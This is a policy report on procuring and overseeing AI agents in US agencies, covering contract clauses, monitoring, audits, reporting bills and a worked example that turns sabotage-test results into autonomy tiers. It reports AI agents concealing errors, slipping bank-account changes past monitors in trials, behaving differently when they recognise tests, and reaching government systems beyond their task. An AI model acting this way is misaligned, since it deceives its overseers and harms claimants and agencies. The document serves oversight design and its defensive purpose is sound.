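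Before deploying a system for a high-impact use, the agency must test it in a way that reflects the expected use. If the agency has no access to the model, it can send queries to the service and examine the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. The agency must also assess the system's likely impact, monitor it after deployment and provide human oversight suited to the use. Where practicable, the system should have a fail-safe that reduces the risk of serious harm.

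An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system, but must conclude in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. An agency with a backlog of 40,000 unprocessed letters might be tempted to claim the second ground. If a high-impact use doesn't meet the practices and has no waiver, the agency must safely stop using the AI for it.

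M-25-21 is stronger than the GSA clause in one way, because it requires the agency to test a system and sometimes to stop using it, whereas the clause only allows the agency to do so. But M-25-21 sets no score that a system must reach. Two agencies could get the same bad result from the same sabotage evaluation, and one might require an officer to approve every payment while the other required no approvals. Each could claim that its oversight suited the use. The memorandum also doesn't bind the vendor, so the agency needs contract terms to get the access and information that its duties require.

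### The Pentagon's 15 days and the missing link

The Pentagon's contract templates of October 2026 give vendors 15 business days, or three weeks, to respond to a notice of non-compliant output. This gives a vendor a fair chance to investigate a strange output, and protects it better than a suspension without warning would. But three weeks is a long time for a system that acts, since the benefits agency would process about 7,000 cases in that period. If the agency adopted a similar term, it should reserve the right to restrict the agent while it waits for the vendor's response.

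A procedure that begins with an output also depends on someone noticing that the output is wrong, which is unlikely if the agent conceals its mistakes. Evaluations can find this behaviour before the agent handles real cases, but a sabotage score from a trial isn't an output in ordinary use, so it wouldn't start the procedure.

None of the accounts of the GSA clause by Will, Legal 500, MeriTalk or Wiley describes a cap on autonomy or a list of permitted tools, let alone one that tightens after a poor evaluation. The clause gives the government the right to test and the right to suspend, but no rule connects the two. M-25-21 requires both testing and human oversight, but leaves the agency to decide how test results should affect oversight. The Pentagon's 15-day period starts with a notice about an output, so an evaluation result alone wouldn't start it.

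### A model update with a worse sabotage score

Suppose the benefits agency has bought its agent under the GSA clause with no extra terms, and lets the agent change payments up to $200 without approval. Before accepting the agent, the agency ran 300 capability trials in which testers told it to change a bank account number secretly. The monitor missed the change in six trials (2%).

The vendor then gives 30 days' notice that it will replace the model. When the agency repeats the test on the new model, the monitor misses 36 of 300 changes, or 12%. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 1% to 4% for the old model and 9% to 16% for the new one, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate set of 300 trials without such instructions, neither model conceals anything.

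The agency may not be able to run these tests in time, because notice of a new model doesn't necessarily include early access to it. According to Mondaq, the March draft covered access to the old and new models at the same time, which would have let the agency finish its tests before switching. Legal 500 lists no such overlap among the duties in the final clause. Without one, the agency should withdraw the agent's right to commit payments on the day the model changes and restore it only after the tests.

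The agency would be in a weaker position if the vendor adjusted the existing model and called the change a routine update. The 30-day notice might not apply, and the vendor could argue that the seven-day notice didn't either, because the model had shown no new tendency to misbehave and its guardrails were unchanged. The agency might then keep relying on the 2% figure for months.

Once the agency has the 12% figure, it can suspend the agent the same day. A better response would be to let the agent keep drafting letters but require an officer to make every payment change. If the agent's accounts are on the agency's own system, the agency can act without anyone else's agreement. If the vendor hosts them, the agency can point to the vendor's duty to supply reasonable means of intervention.

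But the vendor has not broken any promise about sabotage, so the agency would struggle to terminate for cause and therefore to recover any decommissioning costs. It could still end the contract for the government's convenience, a standard right in federal purchasing, but it would then generally owe the vendor for work done and reasonable termination costs. It would also have no obvious claim to a lower price on the grounds that officers were now doing part of the agent's job.

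A manager who saw the 12% could also leave the agent's payment rights in place, because the GSA clause permits a suspension but does not require one. M-25-21 would require her to keep monitoring the agent and to provide suitable human oversight, but she could decide that checking a sample of payments afterwards was enough.

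## How agencies check that restrictions stay in force

An agency that limits what an AI system may do has to keep checking that the limit is still in force. Someone may widen an account's permissions, the vendor may connect a new tool, and the officials who know why the limit exists may move to other jobs. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how the Pentagon oversees its AI projects. It found project officials who did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use.

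### Ten Pentagon projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers the department's "Responsible AI" policy. The policy rests on six tenets from a May 2021 memo, which call for measures including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

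Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output after deployment, and the other seven said someone would. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

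Some of these answers may be less alarming than they sound. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, when a team may not have planned its monitoring yet. The seven positive answers are also uncertain, because officials were describing what they expected to happen after deployment. To verify them, an auditor would need to see alerts, logs and the names of the people who read them.

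GAO warns that its ten cases can't show how common these problems are. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. Even if GAO had drawn its ten at random, three out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%, or 25 to nearly 250 of the 378. There is further uncertainty because the answers predate the department's January 2026 strategy, which pressed for faster adoption.

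Ten cases can show that a problem exists and how it arises. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on its classified systems, and the Air Force reported that its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency. Either problem could stop an official from checking a restriction, because the official can't run the tool that does the check or can't see what the vendor has changed.

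The Pentagon's toolkit, in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, tells teams to confirm that the system's task specification and data inputs are still valid and to watch for changes in how people use the system, including misuse and loss of skill among staff. But the tenets are in a memo, which Czyz points out is "not a department instruction".

The Pentagon also has few people to help teams follow the policy. In 2023 it authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, and by February 2026 it had filled three, as Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the parent office restructured. The individual services carry out most of the policy, but the vacancies leave them with less guidance and training. In April 2026,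 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's implementation plan were incomplete.

A working council that is supposed to help the services share what they learn did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a gap that covered nearly all of the GAO survey. Officials from four parts of the Department of Defense said they had problems during that time that collaboration could have helped with. GAO recommended that the council adopt a charter and that the department address the division's staffing. The department agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. In its 2022 implementation plan, the department had already told the council to adopt a charter, so its agreement is only weak evidence that the council will do so.

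### The authorisation to operate

Federal agencies already have a formal way to let a computer system run on stated terms, keep checking it, and withdraw permission. It is called an authorisation to operate (ATO). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards institute, describes the process in its *Risk Management Framework*. In outline:

1. The agency estimates how much harm would follow if the system's information leaked, became corrupted or became unavailable, and rates the system low, moderate or high.
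2. It chooses security controls to suit that rating from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, and puts them in place.
3. An assessor tests the controls and reports the weaknesses. The system's owner adds a dated plan for fixing them.
4. A senior executive, the authorising official, reads these documents and decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. The decision states any conditions, and either an end date or a schedule for review.
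5. Staff monitor the controls and tell the authorising official about changes.

The authorising official takes personal responsibility for the risk, which is probably the feature of authorisation that most helps keep a use restriction in force. At the benefits agency, the authorisation could state that the agent's account must not be able to commit payments and that only the case search and the document editor may be connected. If a manager later wanted to connect email, she would need a named person to sign for it.

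In continuous monitoring, the agency checks each control at an interval it chooses. Software might compare an account's permissions with the approved list every hour, while an assessor reviews training records once a year. If the agency checked the agent's permissions every 90 days, a mistake made at a random moment would last 45 days on average before the next check. An hourly check would reduce that to half an hour. The agency should therefore make its most frequent checks on controls that someone can change quickly and whose failure would do the most damage.

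The authorising official can withdraw an authorisation if, for example, the system's operators break the conditions or stop monitoring the system. The agency must then stop using it. An official may hesitate to withdraw authorisation when thousands of claimants depend on the system, and will usually prefer to set a deadline for repairs. The authorisation can make the decision easier by providing for partial withdrawal, so that the system loses only one permission after a failed check and letters to claimants still go out.

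An ordinary ATO would miss much of what matters for an AI agent. A security scan can find a server that needs an update, but not an agent that has begun failing to report missing documents. The accounts, servers and network connections may look the same after the vendor replaces the model. The framework calls for a new review after a significant change, but the agency has to state that a new model counts as one. The agency can also add its own tests, including sabotage trials, to the monitoring schedule.

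Restrictions are harder to check when a vendor runs the agent on its own servers. The agency authorises its own use of the service but relies on assessments done by others for much of the equipment behind it. The authorising official may know exactly which staff can log in but have almost no information about who can change the agent's instructions.

### NIST's controls for agents

NIST has begun to adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI. In August 2025 it proposed five "overlays", which are selections of existing controls modified for a particular kind of system. Two are for agents, one for a single agent and one for several working together. In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents. It asked about attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads. It also asked about agents that do harm without any attacker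 because they pursue the wrong objective, which is close to what a sabotage evaluation measures.

The catalogue already has controls that fit three of the four kinds of restriction. "Least privilege" gives an account only the rights its job needs, and an agency would use it to enforce an autonomy cap. "Least functionality" switches off functions the system doesn't need, which suits a tool list. "Dual authorisation" requires two people to approve an action. An agency could use it for human review but would have to adapt the wording, because someone might otherwise argue that the AI agent was one of the two approvers.

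Security controls are a poor fit for limits on task domains. The closest ones restrict access to data, but they do not stop an employee from copying part of a fraud file into the drafting window. An agency could therefore have a complete set of security controls in place while staff use the agent for work it was never accepted for.

An agency also has to know which AI agents it has. A House bill, the AI INSIGHT Act, would set rules for agents on federal civilian networks, with help from the government's cybersecurity agency. Its sponsor says the bill would let an agency find the agents on its systems, limit what each can reach, monitor them and switch them off, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Finding them may be the most valuable part, because every other check misses an agent that a team connects without telling anyone.

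### Evidence for each restriction

An agency shouldn't have to rely on assurances that a restriction is in force. Each kind of restriction leaves evidence, though the agency doesn't always have it.

| Restriction | Evidence | Who usually holds it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy cap | Permission settings; blocked attempts from the agent's own account | The agency, or the vendor if it manages the accounts | The agent may have the same right through another account |
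| Tool list | Tool-call logs | The vendor, if it hosts the agent | The log may omit calls that bypass the logging software |
| Task limit | Planted test cases; access records for forbidden databases | The agency | Test cases may look different from real ones; pasted text leaves no database record |
| Human review | Approval records; planted errors | The agency | A recorded approval doesn't show that anyone read the file |

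Permission settings are the easiest evidence to collect, but people tend to trust them too much. A screenshot of the settings shows one account at one moment. The agent may also belong to a group with wider rights, or act with the rights of whichever officer is logged in. Trying the forbidden action is a more reliable check. Every night, a script could use the agent's own credentials to attempt a $1 change to a dummy payment record and raise an alarm if the change goes through. The script should try every route that can alter a payment, including bulk uploads, because a test of the main screen alone would miss an agent that can change payments through the upload form.

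A tool-call log should show every tool the agent used, when, and with what instructions. The agency can test whether the log is complete by comparing it with another system's records. Suppose the payment system shows 412 changes proposed by the agent's account in one week and the tool-call log shows 409. The three missing entries may come from a fault in the logging software, or the agent may have reached the payment system by a route nobody approved. Until someone explains them, the agency can't claim that the tool list is in force.

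This comparison doesn't work for a tool that leaves no record elsewhere, such as a web search. The agency would need network records for that, and if the vendor hosts the agent, the vendor has those too. Legal 500 points out that a contractor that builds its product on another company's language model may depend on that company for news of changes and security incidents. The GSA clause gives the agency the right to test the model, but a test shows only how the model behaves now, not what it did earlier.

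To check task limits, the agency can plant test cases. It might write letters that raise a suspicion of fraud, mix them with the ordinary post, and see whether the software keeps them from the agent. If the software lets through a share f of forbidden letters, the chance that n planted letters reveal no failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. If the agency plants 10 letters a week and the software lets through one forbidden letter in ten, the agency has a 35% chance of missing the fault in the first week, but only about a 1.5% chance of missing it for four weeks. If the software lets through one in twenty, the chance of missing the fault for four weeks is about 13%.

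Planted letters can make a restriction look more reliable than it is if staff write them from a template or always send them on a Monday. The sorting software may handle them well because they are all alike, and an agent that receives one may recognise it as a test. Old fraud letters with the names changed would be better than invented ones. Even good planted letters test only the automatic sorting, so the agency should also search the agent's prompts for fraud-case reference numbers, which would reveal at least careless copying and pasting.

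Approval records can show when an officer opened a proposal, which documents she opened and when she approved it. If she approved 400 letters and never opened a case file, she didn't check the letters against the files. The records are much weaker evidence that a review did happen, because an officer who leaves each file open for two minutes while answering the phone looks diligent. If managers set a minimum reading time, officers will probably leave more files open but read little more. Only planted errors show whether reviewers catch mistakes, and Green found policies weakest on this point.

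Who collects this evidence also matters. The manager of the payments team wants to clear the backlog, so they shouldn't be the only person to see that the agent's permissions have widened. The agency could report failed checks to the authorising official as well. It should treat missing evidence as a failed check, because otherwise a broken log will look the same as a week without problems.

### The 84 days of the Medicare breach

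On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

The Australian government hadn't bought this agent or given it a task, so there was no acceptance decision, no use restriction and no contract requiring OpenAI to report. The case is therefore poor evidence about how well procurement terms work. But it shows how long a capable developer can take to notice what its own agent has done, and a vendor running an agent for a government agency could be just as slow.

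OpenAI discovered the breach sometime in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, and took the remaining 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Many reporting rules, including the GSA clause, give a contractor 72 hours from discovery to report. Under such a rule, Australia would have heard between 4 August and 3 September, 47 to 77 days after the breach. The rule limits only the time between discovery and notice, so it couldn't have shortened the time OpenAI took to discover the breach.

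Other incidents had the same problem. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest break-in by its models. It also told the State Department that a test model had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August and one in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. Like the Australian government, the department was dealing with an agent it had not accepted for use.

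An agency can shorten the time it takes to discover breaches by requiring closer monitoring. Auditing a small sample of sessions won't be enough to catch rare breaches quickly. Suppose the benefits agency's agent wrongly opens a fraud file once a week, and an auditor reads a random 5% of all sessions. It would take 14 weeks before she was more likely than not to have seen one of these breaches, assuming she recognised it. An automatic alert on the fraud database could catch the first one within minutes.

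The contract can also set a deadline for the vendor to check session logs. If the vendor must check the log of every session within seven days and report any breach within 72 hours of finding it, the agency should hear of a breach within ten days of the event. This applies only to breaches the vendor's check can recognise. To find the rest, the agency needs its own records, such as the access logs of the databases the agent can reach. These logs also record access by agents the agency never bought.

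### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

A bill in the Senate would put some reporting duties into law, although only for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September 2026 as S. 5601. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, a company must meet two tests to be covered:

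- It has, or is seeking, Defense Department contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or for services that use them.
- It spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, or it uses a model from a company that did.

The second test covers a firm that spends little on research but builds its product on a large developer's model. The bill would not directly help the benefits agency, because the agency isn't part of the Defense Department and its contract is far too small.

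The bill described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) would give the secretary of defense 180 days to write the detailed rules. Companies would have to describe their security practices and say who has access to their models' weights. They would also have to disclose theft, sabotage, unauthorised access, and cases where a model had evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. The disclosures about model behaviour would be the most useful to an agency that sets limits on autonomy, since they might include cases where an agent went beyond its task for another customer.

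| Duty | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Certify that the information submitted is still accurate and complete | Contractor | At least every 90 days |
| Report a national security incident, such as theft of model weights | Contractor | 72 hours after discovery |
| Report a material vulnerability or worrying model behaviour | Contractor | Seven days after discovering that it is material |
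| Tell the armed services committees about a 72-hour report | Secretary of defense | Seven days after receiving it |

The deadline for reporting worrying behaviour starts even later than discovery, when the company decides that the behaviour is material. A company might see on 1 March that its agent has ignored an instruction, investigate for six weeks, decide on 12 April that the behaviour is material, and report it on 19 April. It would have met the deadline, but the Pentagon would have gone on using the agent for 49 days. The bill's drafters had a reason for this wording, since a company may need time to find out whether an odd result is real, but they could also have asked for a short early warning before the full report.

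The 90-day certification has a similar weakness. If OpenAI had certified on 1 July 2026 that it knew of no unauthorised access by its agents to the Medicare portal, the statement would have been honest, even though the breach was already 13 days old. Certification probably discourages lying, because a company that knowingly lies to the government risks prosecution, but it can't make a company find breaches it hasn't looked for. A supplier also has a commercial reason not to look very hard, because it reports whatever it finds to its customer.

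The bill also has a different purpose from checking use restrictions, since Banks is mainly worried about espionage. In a letter to Hegseth and the director of the Office of Management and Budget, he warned that employees of AI companies could steal model weights, reveal military uses or insert backdoors, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. The duties described by Vincent and The Vanguard USA cover what happens at the supplier, so they wouldn't reveal whether the Pentagon's own staff had used a model for a forbidden task. OpenAI's monitoring of its Pentagon deployment could catch some forbidden uses, but only in requests that reach its servers.

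S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and isn't law. Jackson's milder House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have the secretary assess the risk from insiders and issue voluntary guidance. If Congress doesn't pass the Senate bill before its term ends in early January 2027, a senator will have to reintroduce it. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats won both chambers in November and voters seem to want action on AI, but what form it will take is unclear. The Senate bill has a sponsor from each party, which should help it return.

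The White House has told AI companies that reporting and fixing security incidents is a national security duty. UA.News notes that the announcement, as Axios reported it, specified no way to check compliance and no penalty for failing to comply.

An agency can test its vendor's reporting without waiting for Congress by staging a breach. A benefits agency, for example, could briefly give its AI agent access to a dummy fraud file, have an official ask the agent to summarise it, and time how long the vendor takes to report the session. If the contract allows ten days and no report arrives by then, the agency knows that a lack of reports from the vendor doesn't mean there were no breaches. The agency should repeat the test at irregular intervals without telling anyone at the vendor in advance.

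## A worked example from test results to contract terms

None of the American rules or contracts described so far specifies how the result of a sabotage test should change what an agent may do. The example below links test results to permissions for the benefits agency. The agency, its test results and its costs are invented, but the methods for setting a tolerance and sizing a test come from published work.

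The agency wants an agent to handle 10,000 files a month. Each file needs a letter and one change to a claimant's record, usually to a payment. Before acceptance the agency ran four tests:

- Accuracy: the agent got 5% of record changes wrong. Officers working alone got 2% wrong.
- Propensity: in 300 trials the agent never concealed a mistake or otherwise sabotaged the work.
- Capability: when testers told it to change a bank account number secretly, it got past the monitor in 6 of 300 trials.
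- Review: officers who checked proposed changes against the file caught 70 of 100 planted errors.

### The four tiers

| Tier | What the agent may do | What officers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read files and draft letters | Make every record change themselves |
| 2 | Change a record after approval | Check each change against the file, then approve or refuse it |
| 3 | Make reversible changes alone, such as to a payment that the agency holds for five days | Audit a random sample afterwards |
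| 4 | Make irreversible changes alone, such as sending money that the agency can't recall | Respond to alarms |

On the scale by Feng and colleagues, Tier 2 would be level 4. Tiers 3 and 4 would both be level 5, although the agency can undo mistakes in Tier 3 but not in Tier 4.

Published security advice partly supports this kind of ladder. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends increasing an agent's independence in steps and classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends requiring human approval before any high-impact action, and Tier 4 would go against that.

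The same guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In August, after an agent incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice. Claimants' files are sensitive, so an agency that followed the advice strictly wouldn't buy this agent. An agency that buys it anyway should at least record why.

### Setting the tolerance

Before it sees any results, the agency should decide how many hidden bad changes it can tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes setting such criteria as an important step before risk assessment begins. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that regulators choose an acceptable level of risk in three main ways, by looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits.

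The agency can start by basing the agent's limit on its own staff's record. Its auditors estimate that officers cover up a mistake in about ten files a month, so it sets the same limit for the agent, counting only bad changes that get past review. Correcting ten files at $400 each would cost $4,000 a month, which is small compared with the staff time the agent could save. But that figure excludes harm to claimants, such as missing a rent payment.

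A single limit would be crude, and many industries use two. Koessler and colleagues cite the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two limits, operators typically must reduce the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The benefits agency could refuse any rate above 100 hidden bad changes a month, accept any rate up to ten, and require further precautions in between.

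The limit of ten files must cover all of the agent's work. If the agency allowed ten for each of three kinds of letter, it would be accepting 30 in total. The US space industry similarly replaced separate limits for three launch hazards, each 30 in a million, with one combined limit of 100 in a million.

### From test runs to files

The largest number of hidden bad changes that the test results leave plausible is

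files × upper bound × (1 − share that reviewers catch).

With 300 clean runs the upper bound is about 1%, or 100 of the 10,000 files. If reviewers catch 70%, 30 remain.

| Sabotage in trials | 95% upper bound | Files a month, no review | Files a month, 70% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in 300 | 1% | 100 | 30 |
| Two in 300 | 2.1% | 210 | 63 |
| None in 900 | 0.33% | 33 | 10 |
| None in 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 3 |

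These are upper bounds, and the true number could be zero. But 300 runs are too few to show that the agent meets the agency's tolerance, even with review, so the agency has to run more trials or give the agent less to do. With about 900 clean runs, it could use Tier 2 for every file. Or it could limit Tier 2 to 3,300 files a month and have the agent only draft for the other 6,700. At a 1% rate, the 3,300 files would have 33 bad changes, and reviewers would miss about ten. The agency would need about 3,000 clean runs to allow unattended changes to all 10,000 files.

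Kaur (2026), who works at the security company APIsec, gets almost the same number, 2,995, for a rate of 0.1% in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur also offers a way to choose the number of runs based on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an agency starts from even odds and thinks accepting an unsafe agent is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. Its clean runs must then shift the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 9,204 runs when comparing a rate of 0.1% with half that rate, about three times the 2,995 above. The usual 95% confidence level therefore reflects a judgment about how bad a mistake would be, and an agency that considers a mistake worse should test more.

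Each failure also increases the number of runs a test needs. In *CORE-RL* (2026), showing that a failure rate is below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. For the benefits agency's 0.1% failure rate and 95% confidence level, the test needs about 3,000 runs with no failures, about 4,700 with one and about 6,300 with two.

The agency therefore has to fix the number of runs in advance. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 3,000 clean runs. If the vendor may start again after each failure, the agent has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) also warns that some statistical bounds become invalid when testers decide when to stop by looking at the data.

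The runs also have to differ. Suppose the testers write 120 letters and reword each one 25 times to get 3,000 runs. If the correlation between results for versions of the same letter is 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the count by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. That leaves the equivalent of about 880 independent runs, which raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.34%. Kaur calls the correction an approximation, but it is good enough to show that rewording letters is a poor substitute for writing new ones.

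Ordinary mistakes need a separate calculation from sabotage. At a 5% error rate, the agent would get 500 record changes wrong each month, and reviewers would miss 150 of them. Officers working alone would get 200 wrong. The agent is therefore somewhat better than the officers when they review its work but much worse without review, so even 3,000 test runs with no sabotage wouldn't justify moving it to Tier 3.

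### When the agent behaves differently under test

The calculation works only if the agent conceals mistakes as often in live work as in the trials, which may not be true if it recognises the trials as tests. Kaur argues more generally that a clean result on test cases puts no upper limit on the rate in live use without an assumption linking test behaviour to live behaviour.

A positive control can test part of that assumption. The vendor supplies a version of the agent trained to conceal mistakes, and the testers run it through the same trials without telling the graders which version it is. If it conceals a mistake in each of 100 trials and the graders catch 60, the bound for the real agent rises from 1% to about 1.7%. But a control that never recognizes it is being tested can't show how an agent that does recognize this would behave. In that case, as Kaur points out, the clean result is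 weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

The agency therefore needs at least one limit that doesn't depend on the trials. At 3,300 files a month, the agent would change about 165 records each working day. If no change may alter the next payment by more than $200, one day's changes could misdirect at most $33,000, even if every change were bad and officers approved them all. If the agency also holds each changed payment for five working days, it has that long to notice a bad change and stop the money.

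### Matching results to restrictions

The three kinds of test result lead to different limits:

| Honest mistakes | Unprompted sabotage | Hides errors when told to | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than officers make | None seen | Rarely | Tier 2, then Tier 3 for reversible changes after enough clean runs |
| No more than officers make | None seen | Often | Tier 2, with officers relying on records the agent can't edit |
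| More than officers make | None seen | Rarely | Tier 2 if review brings the total below the officers' own; otherwise Tier 1 |
| Any number | Confirmed | Rarely | No record changes; at most, drafting from a copy of one file |
| Any number | Confirmed | Often | Reject |

The agency's agent belongs in the third row. It can do the whole job, but it needs a reviewer because of its honest mistakes.

An agent that does well on autonomy tests and has shown no tendency to sabotage can reasonably take on more kinds of letter. It shouldn't automatically get more tools, because a capable agent can do more damage with each one. The agency should also test it on the action it will perform. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* similarly doesn't count good analysis as evidence that a system can safely act alone, so writing good drafts doesn't qualify the agent to change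 payments.

If the agent is good at hiding errors but has shown no tendency to do so, the main problem is that its own account of a case is poor evidence. Officers can still review its work, but only by checking it against the source documents and records that the agent didn't write.

The formula does not apply to confirmed sabotage. It is valid only if sabotage affects files at random, and an agent that hides its mistakes may choose the files that officers are least likely to check. The agency should therefore not let such an agent change records, even though the formula gives 63 files a month after review for two events in 300 runs, which is within the agency's middle band.

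Manufacturers have a similar practice called accept-on-zero sampling, in which the buyer withholds a batch if the sample contains any fault. Quality Digest's *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans* warns that a clean sample doesn't prove the batch is clean and that it only gives the contractor the benefit of the doubt. The agency can likewise treat its 300 clean runs as enough for a limited start under review, but not as proof that the system has no faults.

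After a confirmed event, letting an agent draft from a copy of one file might still be defensible, as it might be for Astra. But an agent that sabotages its work and hides the sabotage well is a bad choice even for that task.

### Promotion and demotion

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose that an agent earn autonomy separately for each skill. The agent is promoted only if people correct its work less often than they did three evaluation periods earlier, the correction rate is below a fixed limit, and a person authorises the promotion. It is demoted automatically if corrections rise too far. *HAIF* (2026) adds minimum waiting periods of three work cycles before the second tier, five before the third and eight before the fourth. Any team member can trigger a demotion, and a lack of staff to check the work is a sufficient reason.

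These rules are sensible, but there is little evidence yet that they prevent harm. Weber and Taneja, who work at the start-up Pheo, ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per group and used another AI model as the judge. They measured the quality of answers, so they didn't test whether promotions under their rule come at the right time.

Military purchasing has much older rules of this kind. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) covers records and administrative procedures as well as goods. Inspectors switch to tighter inspection when two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, and return to normal inspection after five in a row pass. If five batches in total fail under tighter inspection, acceptance stops until the supplier takes corrective action.

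The department has since cancelled that standard. According to Quality Magazine, the 2008 cancellation notice refers buyers to *MIL-STD-1916* or a commercial equivalent. *MIL-STD-1916* also requires the supplier to correct the cause before inspection returns to normal. The benefits agency should copy that requirement, because an agent may have several good weeks only because the letters were easy. It should also restart the count after a model update, since the earlier results came from the old model.

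For Tier 3, the agency could audit 150 random changes a week and demote the agent if seven or more are wrong. An agent with the officers' 2% error rate would fail about 3% of weeks, or one or two weeks a year. An agent with a 5% error rate would fail 63% of weeks and have about a 14% chance of passing two weeks in a row. A lower limit would catch the less accurate agent sooner but demote the more accurate one more often. To keep an agent from moving back and forth between tiers, the agency could require three months at the lower tier before any new promotion.

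No feasible number of trials would justify Tier 4. If the agency could tolerate one hidden irreversible change a year, or one in 120,000 files, it would need about 360,000 clean runs. In Kaur's main example, the feasible maximum is 100,000. *Soei* would let coding agents deploy software unattended if they keep a log that others can replay and a signed record of where each output came from. For a benefits payment, such records would help investigators work out what happened but wouldn't recover the money.

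### Sample terms

The results support these opening terms. Annex A lists the tools, Annex B the trials and pass marks, and Annex C the fees.

1. *Tier. The agent may change records only in Tier 2, in at most 3,300 files a month, and by at most $200 a payment. In all other files it may only read and draft. Tier 4 is not available under this contract.*
2. *Tools. The agent may use only the tools in Annex A. Its account cannot commit a change without an officer's approval, send email or edit logs.*
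3. *Domains. The agent may handle changes of address, changes of rent and requests for forms. The agency shall not send it appeals, suspected fraud or files that record a threat to a claimant's safety.*
4. *Review. An officer must check the source documents before approving a change, and may approve at most 60 changes a day. Silence or an automatic reply is not approval.*
5. *Evidence. The vendor shall deliver complete tool-call logs within 24 hours. A missing log counts as a failed check. Trial results expire after 12 months.*
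6. *Retesting. After any change to the model, its instructions, tools, memory or safeguards, the agent shall work in Tier 1 until it passes the trials in Annex B.*
7. *Promotion. The agent may move up one tier after three months if it passes trials whose number the agency fixed in advance, and if officers caught at least 70% of planted errors in that period. The authorising official must sign the decision and may refuse.*
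8. *Demotion. The agent returns to Tier 1 at once if its trial results expire, a check fails, officers catch fewer than 60% of planted errors, or anyone reports suspected concealment. The lower fee in Annex C applies from that day.*

The fee in the last term lets the agency claim a lower price, which the GSA clause alone did not. A vendor will probably object that one mistaken report could cut its income. The parties could agree that the agency must investigate within ten working days and pay the difference if the report was wrong.

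The contract should also state that the tolerance of ten files is used only to size tests. Otherwise, a vendor might argue that the contract allowed nine concealed errors a month. The 1989 military standard similarly cautions that choosing an acceptable quality level gives the contractor no right to supply a single defective unit.

Promotion needs the authorising official's signature. The Australian Government's *Whole of AI lifecycle* guidance likewise requires its agencies to make people accountable for decisions that result from AI agents, and suggests doing so even when an agent decides alone over several steps.

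### How far to trust the numbers

The figure of 30 files in the first calculation is less exact than it looks. If reviewers actually catch 60% of hidden errors, it becomes 40. If the 300 trials were also 30 letters reworded ten times each, with the same correlation of 0.1, and the graders missed half of the concealments, the total rises to about 150 files a month. All of these assumptions are plausible. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that the main danger of such statistical certificates is that people will treat them as unconditional safety claims.

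The formula also counts every hidden error as equally bad. An underpayment of $5 and a letter that reveals a claimant's new address to a violent former partner each count as one file. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* acknowledges that its own method has the same weakness and can't deal with a rare, very harmful failure that testers never saw. The third term therefore excludes files that record a threat to safety, whatever the trial results.

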